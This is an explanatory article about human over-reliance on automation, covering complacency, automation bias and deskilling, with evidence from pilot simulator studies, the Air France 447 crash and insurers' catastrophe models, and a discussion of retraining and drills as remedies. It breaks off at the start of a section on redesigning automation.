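# Reducing over-reliance on automation: retraining, redesign, changed roles, accepted cost and removal

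## What is over-reliance on automation, and why does reliable automation cause it?

Automation is any system that handles a task or judgement that a person used to handle. Examples include an autopilot that holds an airliner at its altitude, a trading algorithm, software that sorts insurance claims, and a risk model that estimates an insurer's hurricane losses. Usually a person, called the operator, still watches the automation, corrects it and takes over when it fails. The operator might be a pilot, a trader, a claims reviewer or an underwriter (who decides which risks an insurer takes on and at what price).

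When a machine handles routine work and a human is there to catch the exceptions, operators tend to trust the machine if it is usually right. They watch it less, and over the years they lose the skills they would need when it fails. Psychologists and engineers have written about this since at least the early 1980s, mostly about industrial plants and aircraft. Later writers saw the same pattern in finance and insurance, where the automation is often a model and the operator is whoever acts on its figures.

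### Four terms

Over-reliance means relying on automation more than its reliability in the case at hand warrants. A traveller can sensibly use a translation app to read a menu, but signing a lease based on the same app's translation is over-reliance, even though the app is no worse. Watching the operator is therefore not enough to diagnose over-reliance, because an operator who seldom checks a system that seldom fails may be using time well.

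Complacency is checking automation too little because it has usually been right, as when a shopper stops reading receipts because the till has always added up correctly. Automation bias is relying on automated advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. It leads to errors of omission, where the operator misses a problem that the automation did not flag, as when someone sends a letter with "form" in place of "from" because the spell-checker underlined nothing. It also leads to errors of commission, where the operator acts on bad advice despite evidence against it, as when a driver follows the satnav past a sign and the wrong way into a one-way street.

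Deskilling means losing a skill, or never acquiring it, because automation does the task. After ten years of using satnav, a driver may no longer be able to cross a familiar city without it, and a younger driver may never have learnt how.

Researchers long treated complacency and automation bias as separate subjects. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and proposed a single model of both, centred on attention. They found that complacency occurs when operators have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Operators are therefore less to blame than the word "complacency" suggests, since a person with three jobs, one of them automated, has a decent reason to give most of their attention to the other two.

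### Why better automation can leave a worse operator

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of the problem. It is mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. By an irony, Bainbridge meant a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one would expect. A designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates as much of the job as possible. The operator keeps whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary set of tasks that tends to include the hardest ones.

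People who monitor reliable automation rarely see anything go wrong. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarm system is broken. Managers may require a written log to keep operators attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

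Even an alert operator may be unable to check a computer's decisions. A computer that makes fully specified decisions works faster than a person and weighs more variables, so the operator cannot follow its reasoning in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But firms often install the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, which leaves the operator with little basis for overruling it. A trader supervising an algorithm that deals in fractions of a second has this problem, as does an underwriter using a catastrophe model, which is software that simulates many possible disasters to estimate an insurer's losses.

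When automation does the work, operators practise less as well as check less. Bainbridge described process operators moving a plant from one output level to another. An experienced operator makes few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to the new level, while under an inexperienced one it swings back and forth around the target. Physical skills decay without use, especially the fine judgement of how hard and when to act, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may be a novice again when taking over. Such an operator also cannot easily tell whether a strange reading means a fault in the plant or a clumsy correction a moment earlier. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often.

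Bainbridge worried in particular about the next generation of operators. Operators in the early 1980s relied on skills they had learned by running their plants by hand before the computers came, and their successors would not have those skills.

Checking is itself a habit that needs practice, so losing practice can also mean losing the habit of checking. SKYbrary's *Cockpit Automation*, an entry in an aviation-safety reference work, gives the example of the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power to hold a chosen speed. Pilots who always fly with it engaged can quickly lose the habit of scanning the speed indication. If it then disengages, they may not notice even a large deviation. SKYbrary cites the 2009 Boeing 737 accident at Amsterdam, where the crew failed to notice that the engines were at idle during the approach.

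Someone running a process by hand knows what has just changed, what is about to change, and which readings to distrust. This knowledge takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. When automation suddenly hands over control, the operator has no such time to prepare. The automation may also have hidden the problem, because a controller that keeps compensating for a drifting variable conceals the drift until it is too large to correct. The operator should be more skilled and less busy than usual at that point, but is unlikely to be either.

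Unfamiliar faults make the handover even harder. *Flight Crew Reliance on Automation* (Wood, 2004), a study for the UK Civil Aviation Authority, describes an analysis of 230 reports that aircrew filed about malfunctions in flight. Crews had rehearsed the recognised emergencies many times in the simulator and had well-developed procedures for them. Lesser abnormalities often had no obvious solution, so crews resorted to slow reasoning and trial and error, which probably harmed their procedures, communication and awareness of the situation.

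More reliable automation doesn't usually make the whole system worse, but much of the gain can be lost if the operator catches fewer errors. If the automation errs in a share p of cases and the operator catches a share d of those errors, the share of cases in which an error gets through is p(1 − d). Suppose, with invented numbers, that the automation errs once in 1,000 cases and an attentive operator catches nine errors in ten. Ten errors then get through in every 100,000 cases. If the automation becomes ten times more reliable, but the operator now hardly ever sees a failure and catches only one in ten, nine errors get through, just one fewer than before.

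The same formula implies a limit to the damage. If the operator in this example stopped checking altogether, the figure would return to its original ten in 100,000. Any improvement beyond tenfold would be a net gain whatever the operator did. But the formula counts all errors equally, and the limit no longer holds if an operator takes over badly and turns a survivable fault into an accident. Deskilling therefore differs from complacency because it can make each failure more harmful, as well as letting more failures through.

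### What the experiments found

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested the central claim in 1993. Participants performed several flight-related tasks at once, one of them automated, and had to notice when the automation failed. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others. According to Wood's summary, participants detected failures poorly when reliability was constant and efficiently when it varied.

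The comparison separates how reliable a system is from how constant that reliability is, two things that are easily confused in ordinary experience. Operators have no reason to recheck a system unless its reliability changes. Under constant reliability, detection stayed poor even after a catastrophic failure, which suggests that a single failure does not undo what operators learned over a long period without one.

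It is less clear how far the result applies to real operators. To measure detection, experimenters have to make the automation fail far more often than an airliner's autopilot does. Real pilots get fewer reminders that automation can fail, which should make over-reliance worse, but they also have more at stake. The stakes do seem to matter. In other studies that Wood reviewed, pilots were more likely to notice an error in capturing an assigned altitude than an error in a radio call during the cruise.

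Those studies also show automation bias among professionals. Pilots erred 55% of the time when the automation displayed incorrect information and correct information was available to check it against. In one case, nineteen out of twenty experienced crews shut down an engine in response to a false fire warning, with no other indication of a fire. The same pilots had said in questionnaires that an automated warning alone would not convince them that a fire was real. They also believed they had seen other information confirming the warning. Once they had decided to shut down the engine, they carefully checked that it was the correct one.

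The last detail suggests that these crews weren't lazy or half asleep, because they followed the checking procedure they knew but applied it to the wrong question. It also complicates the attention account a little. Inattention explains well enough why an operator misses a discrepancy, but Wood reports that some pilots noticed the automation wasn't doing what they expected, acknowledged it, and were still reluctant to correct it.

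The evidence on flying skill was more limited in 2004, when Wood found very little published research and relied largely on interviews and questionnaires, in which pilots consistently reported some loss of manual skill. Direct measurements of that loss are mainly relevant to what retraining can restore.

### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. The accident has become a standard example of over-reliance on automation, even in fields far from aviation.

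Draeger's *The Autopilot Problem* (2023) recounts that the pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed, failed first, icing up during the flight. The autopilot suddenly disengaged, leaving the pilots in control. *Systemic Risk of Modelling in Insurance*, a 2015 white paper by the Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party, a group of Oxford researchers and insurance practitioners, says the crew then had to work out what was going wrong while correcting it. Because they had not been actively flying the aircraft, they lacked the data for comparison, and they never learnt what the problem was.

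The handover is the part of this case that over-reliance explains best. A pilot who had been holding the aircraft's attitude and power by hand would have had a recent memory of what speed went with them, and might have recognised a false reading. That is plausible, but the white paper does not test what would have happened. Over-reliance does not explain the icing, which was a physical fault, and watchfulness in the cockpit would not have kept the sensors clear. Complacency in the strict sense does not explain much either, since the crew knew that something was wrong and were trying to deal with it.

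The white paper also concludes that expertise degrades without frequent feedback. This may be right, but the paper offers no evidence about how often these pilots flew by hand or how well. Draeger is more cautious and holds that the crash had no single cause, with the functioning of the aircraft and the reaction of the crew both contributing. Neither account is an accident investigation. The white paper uses the crash as an analogy for insurers, and that analogy depends only on the handover.

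The crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore is a better example of a monitoring failure. Wood notes that the automation behaved in a way the crew did not expect, although it had not failed. By the time they noticed the problem, they had too little time to avoid hitting the ground.

Taking control sooner is not always the answer. In some of the incidents Wood studied, crews disconnected the autopilot after the aircraft exceeded its speed limit in turbulence, and then strayed from their assigned altitude. Wood suggests that they could probably have left the autopilot on if they had understood the automation better. Relying too little on automation is also a mistake, and operators will make it more often if a remedy only makes them suspicious.

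### From the cockpit to the underwriter's desk

The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, worked with the insurer Amlin on the dangers of risk models. *The autopilot problem* (Armstrong, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) came out of that work and extended the idea from aviation to trading and underwriting. The white paper of the following year defines the problem broadly, as people depending on a system that was meant to replace a human act and that has turned the human into an overseer. This definition covers catastrophe models as well as cockpit autopilots.

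The comparison between pilots and underwriters holds for skill. The working party asks, for instance, whether underwriters can estimate a risk beforehand without a model. But the comparison fails in at least one important way, because a pilot knows when an autopilot reaches its limits and disengages, while a wrong catastrophe model keeps producing figures in the same format as before. The underwriter may get no signal to take over, and the error may become apparent only through a large loss some years later.

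Underwriters also get feedback much later than pilots. A pilot who handles an aircraft badly sees the result within seconds, but an underwriter who prices hurricane cover badly may collect premiums for a decade before a storm exposes the mistake. Underwriters can therefore hardly learn when to distrust the model, because a decade without large losses could be due to a good model or to luck with the weather.

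Underwriters and modellers in insurance also check for mistakes unevenly. The white paper describes a "biased error search", in which they decide when to start and stop looking for mistakes in ways that tend to confirm what they already believed. For example, they recheck a surprising figure but accept an expected one. The working party attributes this partly to automation bias and partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for one's existing view. It acknowledges that nobody has measured the size of the effect.

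Underwriters also have reasons to follow a model that have nothing to do with attention. MS Amlin's *Don't trust the autopilot*, the insurer's own summary of the research, observes that an underwriter who departs from the market's standard view takes a serious personal risk if the departure turns out badly. It adds that people find a precise number comforting even when they know the precision is spurious. An underwriter may understand the model's faults and still follow it because it is safer to be wrong along with everyone else, and more vigilance would not change that. When every firm reasons this way, the result is shared-model risk, the risk that many firms fail together because they rely on the same or similar models. The 2008 financial crisis is the usual example.

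The working party tried to make the problem measurable. The "autopilot" item in its scorecard for insurers measures the proportion of a model's key figures that arrive too often for anyone to review and challenge them, for example weekly or more often. This is a crude measure, since a firm can have plenty of time to challenge a model and never do so, but it treats the pace of work as the problem rather than the underwriter's character. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly examines how technical design and organisations, as well as users, influence automation bias in the use of AI systems.

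### Five responses

If the operator, the machine and the organisation each contribute to over-reliance, there is more than one place to intervene. Most of what people have tried or proposed falls into five types of response.

- Retraining the operator means providing the practice and knowledge that daily work with the automation no longer provides.
- Changing the automation means redesigning what it displays, how it warns or how much it does, so that the operator stays alert and informed enough to step in.
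- Changing the operator's role means giving the operator a different part in the work, such as making an estimate before seeing the model's figure, an idea that an Oxford project manager floated in *Amlin and Oxford Uni probe modelling risk*, a trade-press report.
- Accepting the cost means keeping the automation in the knowledge that operators will miss some of its failures, and limiting what those failures can do.
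- Removing the automation means giving the task back to people, for good or for part of the time.

Retraining, redesign and a changed role all depend on the operator having a manual fallback, which is a way of doing the task that still works when the automation fails. A pilot, for example, can fly by hand. An underwriter can't simulate thousands of hurricanes by hand, but can still add up how much property the firm insures along one stretch of coast. Without a fallback, an operator who notices a failure can do little more than warn others.

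"Redesign" covers two kinds of change. Some changes to a machine are meant to keep the operator effective, such as a clearer speed display, which helps only if the pilot reads it. Others limit the damage from a failure even if the operator notices nothing, such as a cutoff that halts a trading algorithm after a set loss, or a cap on how much an insurer will cover in one county whatever the model's estimate. This second kind belongs under accepted cost, because whoever installs these limits has already conceded that operators will sometimes miss the failure.

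Bainbridge made much the same distinction for industrial plants. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should do it automatically. An aircraft in flight can't simply be shut down, so someone or something must stabilise it. When a failure unfolds within seconds, as it can in some nuclear reactors, the response must be automatic and reliable, however much it costs. If engineers can't provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge advised against building the process.

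Automatic limits are themselves automation, and people may come to trust them too much. A trading desk that believes its loss limit will always hold has a reason to watch its positions less. In *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend this suspicion to the standard remedies of human-factors engineering, which are training, procedures, design and more automation. They call these remedies ironies in Bainbridge's sense, meaning solutions that increase the problem they were supposed to reduce. Bainbridge had already seen a difficulty with training, because the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

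## What can retraining restore?

For pilots, retraining means simulator sessions and sometimes flying by hand on ordinary flights. How much it achieves depends on which ability has faded, and a course can restore one ability without improving the others. Hand skills are scanning the instruments and moving the controls, while thinking skills include keeping track of the aircraft's position, planning the next step and diagnosing faults. Pilots also need the habit of checking the automation while it works, which depends as much on where they direct their attention as on what they know.

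### Sixteen pilots without their automation

In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots had kept their hand skills well, but their thinking skills had deteriorated significantly. Airline pilots today, by contrast, fly all the time, but automation does much of the work. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested what they could still do without it.

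Sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines took part. They had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, and each spent about five hours on tests in a NASA flight simulator. A co-pilot working with the researchers did routine tasks when asked but never pointed out a problem or suggested a solution.

To test hand skills, the researchers varied the automation while the pilots followed a programmed route. In one condition the autopilot flew. In another the pilots flew by hand but followed the flight director, a display that shows them where to steer. In the most manual condition they worked everything out from the basic instruments. The researchers recorded an error whenever a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed, more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or far enough off course that the course needle reached the end of its scale.

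Hand skills held up fairly well. On the approach to land, pilots using only the basic instruments kept to all 48 assigned altitudes and 45 of 48 assigned speeds. The few who left the approach path noticed quickly and broke off the landing. They did worse in the missed approach, the busy climb away from the runway after an abandoned landing. Without the flight director they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds, against 2 of 32 with it. (The paper's text reverses this comparison, but its table is clear.) Casner and colleagues describe these skills as largely intact, which fits the approach but slightly overstates how well pilots flew the climb.

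The pilots did worse at navigation. A flight management computer normally tracks the aircraft's position and moves on to each leg of the route by itself. The researchers took it away and had the pilots navigate by radio beacons, a method all sixteen had practised thoroughly in their early training but no longer practised. Nearly all could tune a beacon and fly to it, but only one completed the whole exercise without a significant error. Four failed to descend to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Three went below the minimum altitude for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning it. The pilots still knew how to use the equipment, but they neglected to go back to the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next, all of which the computer usually did for them.

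In the last test, the researchers introduced three instrument faults and secretly disabled the system that would have warned the pilots about them. During the first two faults, other instruments still gave correct readings. In the third, a blockage made every airspeed reading wrong, much as icing did on Air France Flight 447.

| Fault | Remarked on a problem | Cross-checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | What happened |
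|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagging altimeter | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Skewed heading indicator | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

Almost every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but about a third failed to compare the faulty altimeter or heading indicator with a working one. All five who didn't check the other altimeters strayed from their altitude. In the airspeed test, fifteen pilots worked out the fault, but fifteen also followed the false reading until the control column shook to warn of a stall, in which the wings lose lift. At the first warning, fourteen correctly lowered the nose, but only five added power. Half the pilots set off the warning at least four times, and one set it off thirteen times.

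About every two minutes, except during the faults, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, about the flight more broadly, or about something unrelated. Unrelated thoughts took up 20.0% of the time with the autopilot on, 11.7% when the pilots followed the flight director by hand, and 6.9% when they flew from the basic instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Mind-wandering was not significantly related to their errors in hand-flying.

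Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their thinking skills if they follow along while the automation works, and lose them if they let their minds wander. This is plausible, but the study tested only sixteen pilots, and a correlation of 0.56 in a sample that small is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Some people may also be both easily distracted and poor at navigating, regardless of the automation. The researchers tested each pilot only once, so they measured weak performance and inferred that skills had been lost from what the pilots reported about their early training.

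The pilots also had no real co-pilot. On an airliner, a second pilot would probably have caught some of these errors, so the figures indicate what one person can do alone rather than how often crews get lost.

### Why other researchers found more erosion in hand skills

For *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, a 2009 doctoral thesis that led to a 2010 journal article, Ebbatson tested 66 airline pilots in a Boeing 737 simulator. They flew in a crosswind with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle. Low cloud hid the runway, so each pilot had to abandon the landing and climb away on one engine. An examiner rated 22% of them tolerable but notably weak, although none of them had failed the regular licence check they had just taken.

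Total flying hours did not predict performance. The number of approaches a pilot had flown by hand in the past month, three on average, was a better predictor. Pilots with more of this practice held their speed more steadily on the approach (a correlation of −0.44 between practice and variation in speed) and made smaller, smoother corrections. Ebbatson compared recent practice with about seventy measures of performance. Chance alone would produce about four statistically significant links, but there were twelve, all in the same direction.

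It is unclear whether flying by hand more often causes better manual skills. Ebbatson notes that pilots' own attitudes partly determine how often they disconnect the autopilot, and those who fly well by hand may do it more often. The same problem applies to *Impact of Glass Cockpit Experience on Manual Flight* (Young, Fanjoy and Suckow, 2006), which found weaker manual skills and less effective cross-checking among those of its 110 experienced pilots who were more inclined to use automated modes. Weak skills could just as easily have led those pilots to prefer automation.

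Comparing pilots whose rosters determine how much they practise avoids some of this problem. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) tested 27 long-haul captains, who had averaged 3.4 landings in the past 30 days, and 30 short-haul first officers, who had averaged 16.6. The airline picked almost all of them at random and scheduled the test as part of their work, because the researchers expected volunteers to be unusually good. After an abandoned landing, the autopilot and flight director failed, and the pilots had to fly the second approach by hand. Seven captains (25.9%) and two first officers (6.7%) deviated further than their licence allows.

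The captains were also twenty years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft, so practice is not the only possible explanation. Training may also explain part of the gap. Both groups attended four simulator events a year, but the captains' latest sessions had concentrated on command decisions and the first officers' on manual flying. The gap therefore doesn't necessarily show that simulator training is no substitute for daily flying. If training did contribute, the content of a simulator session matters more than its frequency.

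Haslbeck and Hoermann's larger study, *Flying the Needles* (2016), separated rank from type of flying by comparing captains and first officers on short-haul and long-haul fleets. The 126 randomly selected pilots flew an approach from the basic instruments. Fleet type predicted performance best, with long-haul pilots doing worse. Recent practice was a significantly stronger predictor than time since flight school or total experience.

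These results conflict less with Casner's than they seem to. Casner and colleagues counted only large deviations, and on the approach path they recorded one only when the needle reached the end of its scale. Haslbeck's limit was tighter, and Ebbatson measured how smoothly pilots moved the controls, so a rusty pilot could pass Casner's test and do poorly on the other two. Ebbatson's pilots also had to handle a failed engine. Casner and colleagues read Ebbatson's results as "rustiness" that led to few operationally significant errors.

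Casner's study was also poorly suited to detecting an effect of practice. Its pilots were volunteers, and only two of the sixteen ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off, too few to compare with the rest. Eleven practised with the autopilot off and the flight director on, but Casner and colleagues doubt that this is enough to maintain instrument-scanning skills, since a computer still calculates where to steer.

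Every pilot in Casner's sample had trained extensively on basic instruments before automation took over, and the researchers warn that their findings may not hold if airlines give future pilots less of this training. Bainbridge had the same worry about plant operators in 1983. Practice can refresh a skill that someone once had, but a pilot who never learned to fly well by hand needs longer and more expensive training.

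Pilots' hand-flying skills do decline, mostly in precision, and recent practice probably prevents this. Casner, Ebbatson and Haslbeck did not retrain the weaker pilots and test them again, so their studies don't show whether a short course restores the lost skill.

### Does practice prepare pilots for surprise?

Seven of Casner's sixteen pilots said that they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training. They did no better than the others on any of the three faults. A modest benefit could have gone unnoticed with so few pilots. But the researchers, citing a study by Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) of how airlines train for abnormal events, suggest that airlines may have pilots rehearse only a few familiar failures, and that pilots may learn to handle those without learning how to approach an unfamiliar one.

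Licence checks have to be standardised so that every pilot faces a comparable test, which makes them easy to predict. A pilot who knows that an engine is about to fail gets practice in responding to the problem but very little in recognising it. This is consistent with the incident reports in Wood's study, where crews struggled most with faults they had not rehearsed.

Annemarie Landman and colleagues tested whether less predictable training would help pilots. A thesis on what appears to be the same experiment, *Using Unpredictability and Variety in Pilot Training to Improve Performance*, describes 21 airline pilots in two groups who took a short simulator course with half an hour of flying. One group trained on predictable exercises without variety, and the other on varied, unpredictable ones. When both groups then faced a surprise, pilots from the unpredictable course managed throttle and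 airspeed more effectively, according to PsyPost (2018). The two groups did not differ significantly on control tests.

The equal scores on the control tests are encouraging because they suggest that the unpredictable course improved how pilots handle surprise in particular, not just their flying in general. Landman thinks that varied practice improves a pilot's understanding of the aircraft, which makes it easier to switch quickly to a new explanation when the first one fails. Landman also suggests teaching pilots to manage stress and to analyse a situation step by step. But this is one small trial with very little training, and years may pass between a course and the failure it was meant to prepare a pilot for.

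The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) says in *Flightpath Management* (2022), an advisory circular for airlines, that many required hand-flying exercises are so well known and repetitive that they may not measure a pilot's true skill. It recommends adding unexpected scenarios, such as hand-flying a visual approach from 20 miles out with no flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from air traffic control. Airlines can do this fairly cheaply because they already pay for the simulator sessions.

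### Can training restore the habit of checking?

Complacency is harder to train away because pilots are already able to check their instruments. Anyone in Casner's study could have looked across at the other altimeter. But pilots seldom have a reason to check, and a training session is a poor place to practise checking without one, because everyone in a simulator expects something to go wrong. A pilot can cross-check perfectly for two hours while being examined and go back to glancing at the instruments the next morning.

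Flying by hand holds pilots' attention, as the fall in unrelated thoughts from 20.0% to 6.9% shows. But that fall occurred while they were flying by hand, so it isn't evidence that they watch the autopilot any better once they switch it back on.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from their review of the experiments that simple practice does not overcome complacency. A trainer can also make the automation fail during training, so that operators learn from experience that it can fail. The 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh suggests that one failure would not be enough. Trainees would probably need repeated and irregular failures, and perhaps reminders on the job afterwards. Such reminders would begin to redesign the work, for instance by having the automation return control to the operator at intervals.

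Casner and colleagues are also doubtful about this aim. They suggest more active monitoring as one way to preserve thinking skills, but ask whether people can get better at monitoring automated systems at all.

Regulators nevertheless depend on it. In *Update on U.S. Flight Path Management Advisory Circular* (2022), a paper presented to the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United States described monitoring and cross-checking as possibly the last line of defence against an accident, and said that airlines must train crews in them. The requirement makes sense as a precaution, but the case that training works is weaker for monitoring than for the other two abilities.

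### Hand-flying with passengers on board

Simulator time is limited, so regulators have also encouraged pilots to practise on ordinary flights. According to the FAA Air Carrier Training Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Recommendation 16-9* of August 2016, the FAA issued a safety alert in January 2013 that encouraged airlines to include manual flying in training and passenger operations. European regulators published a bulletin in April 2013 warning that continuous use of automation does not maintain manual skills.

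Three years after the alert, the FAA could not tell how much difference it had made. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's inspector general, found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. The FAA estimated that pilots used automation for 90% of flight time. It lacked a sufficient process for assessing pilots' manual flying skills or their ability to monitor automation, and had not ensured that airlines' training gave enough attention to manual flying. The FAA agreed with one of the audit's two recommendations and partly agreed with the other.

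The committee made its recommendation later that year, and the FAA issued the advisory circular in November 2022. The circular advises airlines to permit and encourage hand-flying, at times for the whole departure and arrival and potentially for an entire flight. It also recommends that pilots practise with different combinations of automation, including with the flight director off, which addresses Casner's complaint about following its commands. The circular is not binding, but separate regulations require airlines to train pilots in certain manual tasks, including recovering from a stall and flying without reliable airspeed readings.

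The FAA still lists the circular as active, but that does not show that pilots fly by hand more often or any better. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, notes that current rules do not require manual practice more often than the annual proficiency check, and do not consistently assess manual flying separately from managing the automation.

Accident figures are unlikely to show whether the policy works. Leonidov counted 73 cases of lost control in safety reports covering 2010 to 2024, and 41 of them involved weak manual flying, late recognition of the aircraft's state or wrong control inputs. That category mixes hand skills with thinking skills, and Leonidov acknowledges that the effect of skill loss is hard to separate from other factors that contribute to an accident. Counting how often crews disconnect the autopilot would test more directly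 whether the advice has changed anything, and flight recorders already collect that information.

Nobody has a good basis for saying how much practice is enough. The committee knew of no evidence for a specific target, such as ten hours a month, and the FAA advises airlines against quotas unless they have scientific support. Leonidov tries to calculate a figure using a standard formula for forgetting, R(t) = R(0)e^(−λt), in which R is skill level, t is time without practice and λ is the rate of decay. Leonidov assumes that thinking skills fall by 30% in four months and that pilots should stay above 80% of their original level. This gives a λ of about 0.09 per month, so a pilot would fall to 80% after roughly two and a half months without practice.

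The arithmetic is correct, but the study Leonidov cites does not support the 30% figure. In that paper, 30% is the share of the variation in navigation errors that was associated with mind-wandering. Casner and colleagues did not test anyone before and after four months. Until someone measures the decay properly, the FAA is right to avoid quotas, though without one an airline can encourage manual flying in its written policy while its pilots do very little of it.

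Practising on passenger flights also has risks. Ebbatson's thesis opens with an Airbus A321 whose crew chose to fly the approach to East Midlands airport by hand in fairly good weather. They had not selected the right mode, so the flight director did not prompt them to descend and the aircraft ended up slightly too high. The crew noticed, turned the flight director off and continued on the basic instruments. They had enough distance to correct the small error, but the pilot could not keep the approach stable and let the speed fall too far. The aircraft landed heavily and its tail struck the runway, causing substantial damage. Investigators found nothing wrong with the aircraft and judged the pilot's manual skill inadequate.

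The accident can support an argument for more manual practice or for more use of the autopilot. A more practised pilot would probably have landed safely, and so would this pilot with the autopilot on. Some of the pilots Ebbatson interviewed called manual flying a "catch 22" because if they disconnect the automation they may stray outside limits and add to their workload, but if they leave it on their skills decay.

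The FAA leaves the decision to the captain, who should consider the weather, traffic, fatigue, the crew's experience and the condition of the aircraft. This is a sensible way to choose a safe moment, but a less reliable way to ensure that the pilots who need practice get it, because pilots may not know how rusty they are. In a study described in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?*, thirty airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. They believed they had kept a high degree of skill, but their performance on all five fell below the standard for a US airline pilot's licence. By contrast, 77% of Ebbatson's pilots thought their manual flying had deteriorated.

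Long-haul pilots most need practice in manual flying but have the fewest opportunities for it. They make few landings, and on flights with extra crew some may get none. Haslbeck and Hoermann suggest rostering them on short-haul flights as well, or moving them between fleets more often. This would give them practice without adding flights, but airlines would have to keep pilots qualified on more than one kind of aircraft, or retrain them more often. Commercial pressure favours less training. Haslbeck and colleagues observe that the industry tries to reduce compulsory hours of manual training with every new type of aircraft.

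The skills that decay most are also the safest to practise. While the autopilot flies, a pilot can estimate when to begin the descent and compare the answer with the computer's, or follow the route on a chart. Casner and colleagues point out that crews are already expected to do this as standard procedure, and cite good evidence that simulators running on an ordinary computer can help maintain these skills. If an airline has money for only one kind of extra practice, navigation and diagnosis are probably the better choice, with enough hand-flying to keep that skill from fading. Long-haul crews may be the exception, because they seem to need extra practice in both.

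### Rehearsing the failure of a model

Underwriters have no equivalent of the licence check. The Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party suggested that insurers might borrow aviation's idea of training staff to handle failures, in this case the total or partial failure of a risk model. In a total failure, the model is unavailable and underwriters must price a risk or decide how much cover to offer without it. Practising this would exercise thinking skills much as Casner's navigation test did, and would show whether the firm has a manual fallback.

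It is probably more important to rehearse a partial failure, in which the model keeps running but gives wrong answers. Trainers could plant an error in a set of results and see whether anyone finds it. The working party describes an error at the bank JP Morgan that would make a good template. A mistaken spreadsheet formula halved the volatility in a model of value at risk, which estimates how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. The model therefore understated the risk, and the error contributed to billions of dollars in losses. Managers had been under great pressure to reduce the value-at-risk figure. To counter biased error search, a drill based on this case should include planted errors that make the results look better as well as ones that make them look worse.

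The working party also recommends checking randomly selected decisions and model results, including those that look normal. Its scorecard gives a firm the best mark if an apparently normal decision has at least a 10% chance of a careful check, and the worst if the chance is below 0.1%. Unlike a yearly drill, random checks are part of ordinary work, so they may build the habit of checking better than a course would. The working party adds that staff need to understand why the checks are done, and that managers must support the checks even when they are inconvenient.

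It also suggests reverse stress testing, which starts with the ruin of the firm and looks for the least extreme event that could cause it, whereas an ordinary stress test starts with a disaster and estimates the loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insurer has $400 million of capital and covers $2 billion of property along one stretch of coast. A storm that destroyed a fifth of that property by value would use up all the capital. Underwriters can then discuss whether such a storm is conceivable, and what the firm would do about it, without first agreeing on its probability.

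This exercise gives underwriters practice in reasoning that a catastrophe model normally does for them. It can also expose over-reliance, since a model's risk estimate may be very low only because the model assigns the disaster a very low probability. The exercise loses much of its value if the firm uses the same model to estimate the damage. The working party says more generally that stress scenarios are independent of the model only if they do not rely on its output.

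The working party also proposed a market-wide exercise on the effects of a major flaw in a major model. All of these are proposals, and the working party reports no trial of whether underwriters who rehearse model failure become better at noticing it. Insurance has no evidence on this that matches even Landman's study of 21 pilots.

Drills will probably also help less in insurance than in aviation. Engineers know how an aircraft responds to its controls, so a simulator can show a pilot the real consequences of a mistake. The designer of an underwriting drill does not know the true risk of a hurricane and can only tell trainees whether they found the error planted in the exercise. Trainees may become good at finding planted errors but still miss kinds of flaws that no designer thought to include.

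## Can automation be redesigned to keep its operators alert?

An airline pilot spends a few days a year in the simulator and hundreds of hours watching an autopilot. The time spent watching probably shapes the habit of checking more than any course does. To keep operators alert during that time, designers can leave more of the decision to them, hand the task back from time to time, plant faults for them to find, show more clearly what the machine is doing, or change how it presents advice. Most of these changes make the automation less convenient in normal use, so they are worthwhile only if they help enough on the rare occasions when it fails.

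### Leaving the choice to the operator

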